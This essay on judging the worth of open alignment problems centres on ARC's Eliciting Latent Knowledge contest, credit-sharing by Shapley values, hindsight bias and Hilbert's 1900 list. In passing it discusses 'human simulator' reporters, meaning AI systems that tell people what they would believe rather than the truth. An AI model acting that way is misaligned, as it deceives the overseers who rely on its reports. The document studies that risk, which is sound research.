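Participants can describe influences that don't appear in a bibliography, but those who stayed in the field are more likely to do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 16 of 160 entrants stayed, and that half of them later wrote about the contest, compared with 2% of those who left. There would be about eight accounts from people who stayed and three from people who left, so a reader would get the impression that most entrants stayed, when only a tenth did. Testimony from people with less reason to be grateful is therefore especially useful. One entrant, commenting under the Alignment Research Center's first-round results, had spent a lot of time in what seemed to be dead ends but had picked up a few basics of modern machine learning.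 That is a benefit, though an ordinary course would have provided it too.

If ELK works as a test, much of its value should come from people dropping methods after noticing that they could produce the human simulator. Such methods leave almost no trace, because a researcher who finds the flaw within a few hours has nothing to publish. ARC's contest is an exception, since the judges published the counterexamples that defeated most entries. But people had invented those methods for the contest, and probably few of them would otherwise have built one. The refutation of CCS is well documented because people had already built the method and published it. To learn about the unpublished cases, an assessor would have to interview research teams and ask to see dated notes.

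It is easy to see what entrants did after a contest, but hard to tell how much the contest influenced their careers. Jacob Hilton, who won money in the first round, later joined ARC and became its executive director, according to *Jacob Hilton*, a profile by MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. That is about as good an outcome as a contest meant to find people to hire could have. But Hilton has a doctorate in set theory and came to ARC from OpenAI, where he had worked on interpretability and on training models from human feedback, so ARC might well have found him without a contest. Only he and ARC could say how the hiring came about, and even they could only guess whether it would have happened otherwise.

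### Dividing the credit

Even when a problem clearly contributed to a result, other people usually contributed too. For example, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the ELK contest, it also gave David Dalrymple $5,000 for a proposal he had already made. He later explained, in a comment under the first-round results, that he would have been about half as likely to have the idea if he hadn't read an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. So "based on Shapley value" he suggested that ARC give Viteri 25% of the prize ($1,250), and he believed that it did.

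If we credit each person with the difference that their absence would make, the shares may not add up to 100%, as Sempere (2019) explained in *Shapley values*. Viteri would get half, which might seem more natural, because the idea would have been half as likely without his comment. But Dalrymple would get all the credit, since there would have been no idea without him, and the total would be 150%. The total can also be too small. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and the world would still have had it if either had been absent, so neither would get any credit.

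The Shapley value divides credit into shares that always add up to the whole. Each contributor's share is the value they add when contributors arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival. If the idea is worth 1, Dalrymple alone is worth 0.5 on average, because he would have had the idea half the time. Viteri alone is worth 0, and the two together are worth 1.

| Order of arrival | Dalrymple adds | Viteri adds |
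|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple, Viteri | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Viteri, Dalrymple | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 |

This calculation takes the problem as given. Suppose we count ARC as a third contributor and assume nobody would have had the idea if ARC had not posed ELK. Any group without ARC is then worth 0, ARC and Dalrymple together are worth 0.5, and all three are worth 1.

| Order of arrival | ARC adds | Dalrymple adds | Viteri adds |
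|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, Dalrymple, Viteri | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ARC, Viteri, Dalrymple | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dalrymple, ARC, Viteri | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dalrymple, Viteri, ARC | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Viteri, ARC, Dalrymple | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Viteri, Dalrymple, ARC | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 |

ARC and Dalrymple each get 42%, because the idea could not have existed without either of them. Viteri's share falls from 25% to 17%.

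The assumption that nobody else would have posed the problem is generous to ARC. Let *r* be the chance that somebody else would have posed it in time for Dalrymple and Viteri to do the same work. The shares are then a weighted average of the two cases above, and ARC's share is (1 − *r*) × 5/12:

| Chance that someone else poses the problem | ARC | Dalrymple | Viteri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42% | 42% | 17% |
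| 50% | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 90% | 4% | 72% | 24% |
| 100% | 0% | 75% | 25% |

ARC's share therefore ranges from nothing to almost half, depending on a number nobody knows. The shares also depend on whom we count. In its contest announcement, ARC traced all its counterexamples to an ontology mismatch between the predictor and the human, which is the older problem of ontology identification. If whoever stated that problem was also indispensable, the three indispensable contributors each get 7/24 (29%) and Viteri gets 1/8. Sempere pointed out the same effect in charity. If saving a life needs a donor, a charity, an evaluator to recommend the charity and a philosopher to publicise it, each gets credit for a quarter of a life.

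Another of Sempere's examples favours the person who poses the problem. An organisation creates a job that any of several otherwise idle applicants could do equally well. With one applicant, the two split the credit evenly. With three, the organisation gets 75%, and with *n* it gets *n*/(*n* + 1), because it adds the full value in every ordering except those where it comes first. The entries in ARC's contest converged a great deal, so many of the ideas could have come from any of several people. That raises ARC's share compared with any one entrant's.

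None of this determines how much value there is to divide. When ARC announced the early prizes, including Dalrymple's, it also added counterexamples relevant to the winning proposals to its list. An assessor who thinks the proposal led nowhere will care little about who owns 42% of it.

### Distortions of hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* quotes the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt, who observed that researchers usually judge a result's novelty only after seeing it, when this bias has already set in. The economists therefore launched a platform that collects predictions of a study's results before the study begins.

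The flaw in CCS, for example, looks obvious once someone has seen the two-line proof. One assessor may then conclude that the critics didn't need ELK. Another may reread ARC's earlier warning about reporters that just try to look consistent, and conclude that ARC had foreseen the flaw. Neither has much reason for confidence, because the people who found the flaw were optimistic about the method at first, even though ARC had already published its warning.

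The choice of examples also distorts the judgment. *Open Problems* supported its case for publishing problems with Hilbert's list, the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven problems with million-dollar prizes, a list of 14 problems in artificial life, and an online collaboration that had "probably solved" its first problem within seven weeks. People still remember all of these. A fair estimate of what such lists achieve would also have to include forgotten ones, which are hard to find. ELK is a biased example too, since people ask what it achieved largely because it became well known.

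Some benefits would appear only if a danger arose. ARC wrote that the failures it described "may or may not come up in practice". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there was a 20% chance of human simulators arising in powerful systems, and that work on ELK would make people five percentage points more likely to catch them in time. The work would then have a 1% chance (0.2 × 0.05) of preventing a disaster, which could be well worth the effort. But there would be an 80% chance that the danger never arose and the work looked wasted. Judging it by the outcome would be like judging fire insurance by whether the house burned down. It would be better to judge whether 20% was a reasonable estimate at the time, but very few people write down their estimates.

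If a problem turns out not to arise, only some of the benefits of working on it remain. For example, if training on easy questions turns out to give honest answers on hard ones, a method of ruling out the human simulator would be worth little, but somebody who learned to look for counterexamples by working on ELK would still have that skill. Anyone judging the problem's value therefore has to separate the benefits that depend on the danger being real from those that don't. The second kind are usually smaller and easier to get in other ways.

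### Historians on Hilbert's problems

The best-documented case outside AI is the list of 23 problems that the mathematician David Hilbert presented in 1900. Historians have had more than a century to assess it and still disagree.

Sources disagree on how many of Hilbert's 23 problems have been solved. Davis (2002), in *Twenty-three Hard Ones*, counted three as unsolved. *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (Simons Foundation, 2026) lists only seven as simply resolved, five as resolved for some cases, three as unresolved, one as too vague, and seven as "It's complicated". Most of the difference comes from how strict the standards are, not from new discoveries. Verdicts can also change. Josip Plemelj published a solution to the 21st problem in 1908, and mathematicians accepted it until Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample in 1990.

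Assessments of the list's influence vary more widely. The historian Jeremy Gray thinks it quickly drew young mathematicians to the problems. In 1904 Serge Bernstein travelled from Paris to Göttingen, where Hilbert taught, to present a proof about one of them. Ludwig Bieberbach solved part of another in 1908, attracted by the fame it could bring. Gray also credits the problems with stimulating algebraic number theory and reopening the study of partial differential equations. But most of Hilbert's own students worked on other things. The solution of the ninth problem, which Gray dates to 1927, depended partly on luck, because Emil Artin had found an important earlier result almost by accident.

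Grattan-Guinness was less impressed in *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900*. He thought Hilbert had made a personal selection, apparently in a hurry. Some of the items aren't really problems, such as the call for "further development" of the calculus of variations, which Hilbert had recently taken up. Hilbert mentioned Fermat's last theorem and the three-body problem in his introduction but left both off the list, and he neglected most of applied mathematics. Charlotte Angas Scott, who reported on the congress for the American Mathematical Society's *Bulletin*, described "a rather desultory discussion" after the lecture, and only two people commented. Grattan-Guinness suspected that the list's later glamour had distorted mathematicians' priorities somewhat.

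Michael Atiyah and Vladimir Arnold, two prominent mathematicians whom Davis quotes, also played down the list. Atiyah thought that Hilbert's own research had much more influence than his problems, and Arnold thought the same of the work of Henri Poincaré and Hermann Weyl. Poincaré gave his own, less specific suggestions for the future of mathematics at the congress of 1908, and they are less well known than Hilbert's. If both Davis and Arnold are right, Hilbert's precise list won more attention than Poincaré's vaguer suggestions, even though Poincaré had the deeper influence. One pair of mathematicians can't establish a rule, but this case is a reason not to treat attention as a measure of influence.

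Precision also had drawbacks. Hilbert's statement of the twelfth problem contained mistakes that, according to the Simons Foundation, probably delayed progress, although the problem also gave rise to an entire branch of number theory. Solving a good problem can even end a line of work. Gray quotes Jean-Pierre Serre, who had wanted to solve the fifth problem when he was young and thought that its solution "all but killed the problem", since it left almost nothing worth asking.

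Hilbert also misjudged how hard some problems were. In *The Hilbert Challenge*, a review of Gray's book on the subject, Graves (2001) notes that Hilbert expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved before the seventh problem. Two mathematicians solved the seventh in 1934, and the Riemann hypothesis was still unsolved decades later.

The comparison with alignment is limited. A mathematical proof has value even if nobody was in danger, whereas a solution to ELK matters mainly if AI systems would otherwise mislead people. Mathematicians also had many specialists and no deadline. In 1905, when Hilbert's list was as old as ELK is now, an assessor would have known about one complete solution, Bernstein's result, and a dull discussion in Paris, and might reasonably have concluded that the list had minor importance. We should therefore be careful about dismissing ELK after five years. But alignment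 researchers may not have a century, and a problem whose value becomes clear only after that long might be no use for making AI safe.

### The evidence for ELK and ontological crises

The table applies the procedure to the main benefits claimed for the two problems. The strength ratings combine how clear it is that people used the problem and how likely it is that they would have managed without it.

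| Claimed benefit | Best evidence | Strength | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELK: clearer understanding | Friedl and colleagues turned it into definitions and a theorem | Fairly strong | Whether work on honest AI would have reached the same distinctions |
| ELK: a test for methods | Critics of CCS knew the report, and its argument shaped their predictions | Moderate | Methods dropped in private; how soon ordinary checks would have found the flaw |
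| ELK: a focus for newcomers | 197 contest entries, and a winner who later ran ARC | Strong for attention, weak for careers | What the other entrants did next |
| ELK: guidance for strategy | ARC chose several later problems because of it | Weak | What ARC would have studied instead; whether real training produces human simulators |
| Ontological crises: clearer understanding | Later researchers took up the question, and ARC cited de Blanc's paper as an early write-up | Moderate | Who else would have stated it, and when |
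| Ontological crises: a test for methods | The diamond-making agent, which shows how a plausible design goes wrong | Weak | Any design that somebody changed or dropped because of it |
| Ontological crises: a focus for newcomers | The diamond exercise for applicants in 2022 | Very weak | How many people tried it, and what they did later |

ELK has more evidence in its favour in almost every row, but it also took far more work. De Blanc's contribution was one short paper, and it's hard to find later work that uses his formula. Even so, the paper was probably worth the time he spent on it if it brought forward the discussion of ontology identification by only a few months. ELK's benefits have to be weighed against thousands of hours of other people's work as well as ARC's own.

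Some of the missing data could still be collected, since ARC could write to its entrants and ask what they did next. But nobody can now find out how soon the critics of CCS would have noticed its flaw if they had never heard of ELK, because they already know what the flaw is.

### What to record in advance

Someone who poses a problem today can avoid part of this difficulty by writing down dated predictions with probabilities. For example, they might give a 60% chance that, within two years, at least one published paper will report changing a method because of a listed counterexample. They should also estimate how likely the same change would be if the problem had not been posed. It would also help to say now what evidence would show that the problem had dissolved, because its supporters will find that harder to admit later.

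Before publishing a problem, researchers can directly test the claim that it exposes flaws in methods. They could recruit forty other researchers who haven't seen the problem, show it to twenty of them chosen at random, and ask all forty to find the weaknesses in the same proposed method. If twelve of the twenty who saw the problem find the flaw and only six of the others do, the difference is a rough measure of what the problem adds, and hindsight can't affect it. With groups this small, the difference could be partly luck, so the test would be worth repeating with other methods. ARC can no longer do this with most alignment researchers, because they know ELK too well, but it could try with newcomers.

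Contest organisers can ask all entrants, including the unsuccessful ones, for permission to contact them after two years and again after five. They can then compare people who narrowly won a prize with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups were probably about equally able. ARC gave 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, so it already has two such groups, though small ones. The comparison would show how winning affected people, but not how the problem affected everyone who entered.

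If the counterexamples were numbered, researchers could more easily mention that, say, number 7 had made them abandon an idea, and a public page could collect these notes. Organisers could also ask each entrant which paper or comment they could least have managed without. Dalrymple could answer that question about Viteri because he still remembered where his idea came from.
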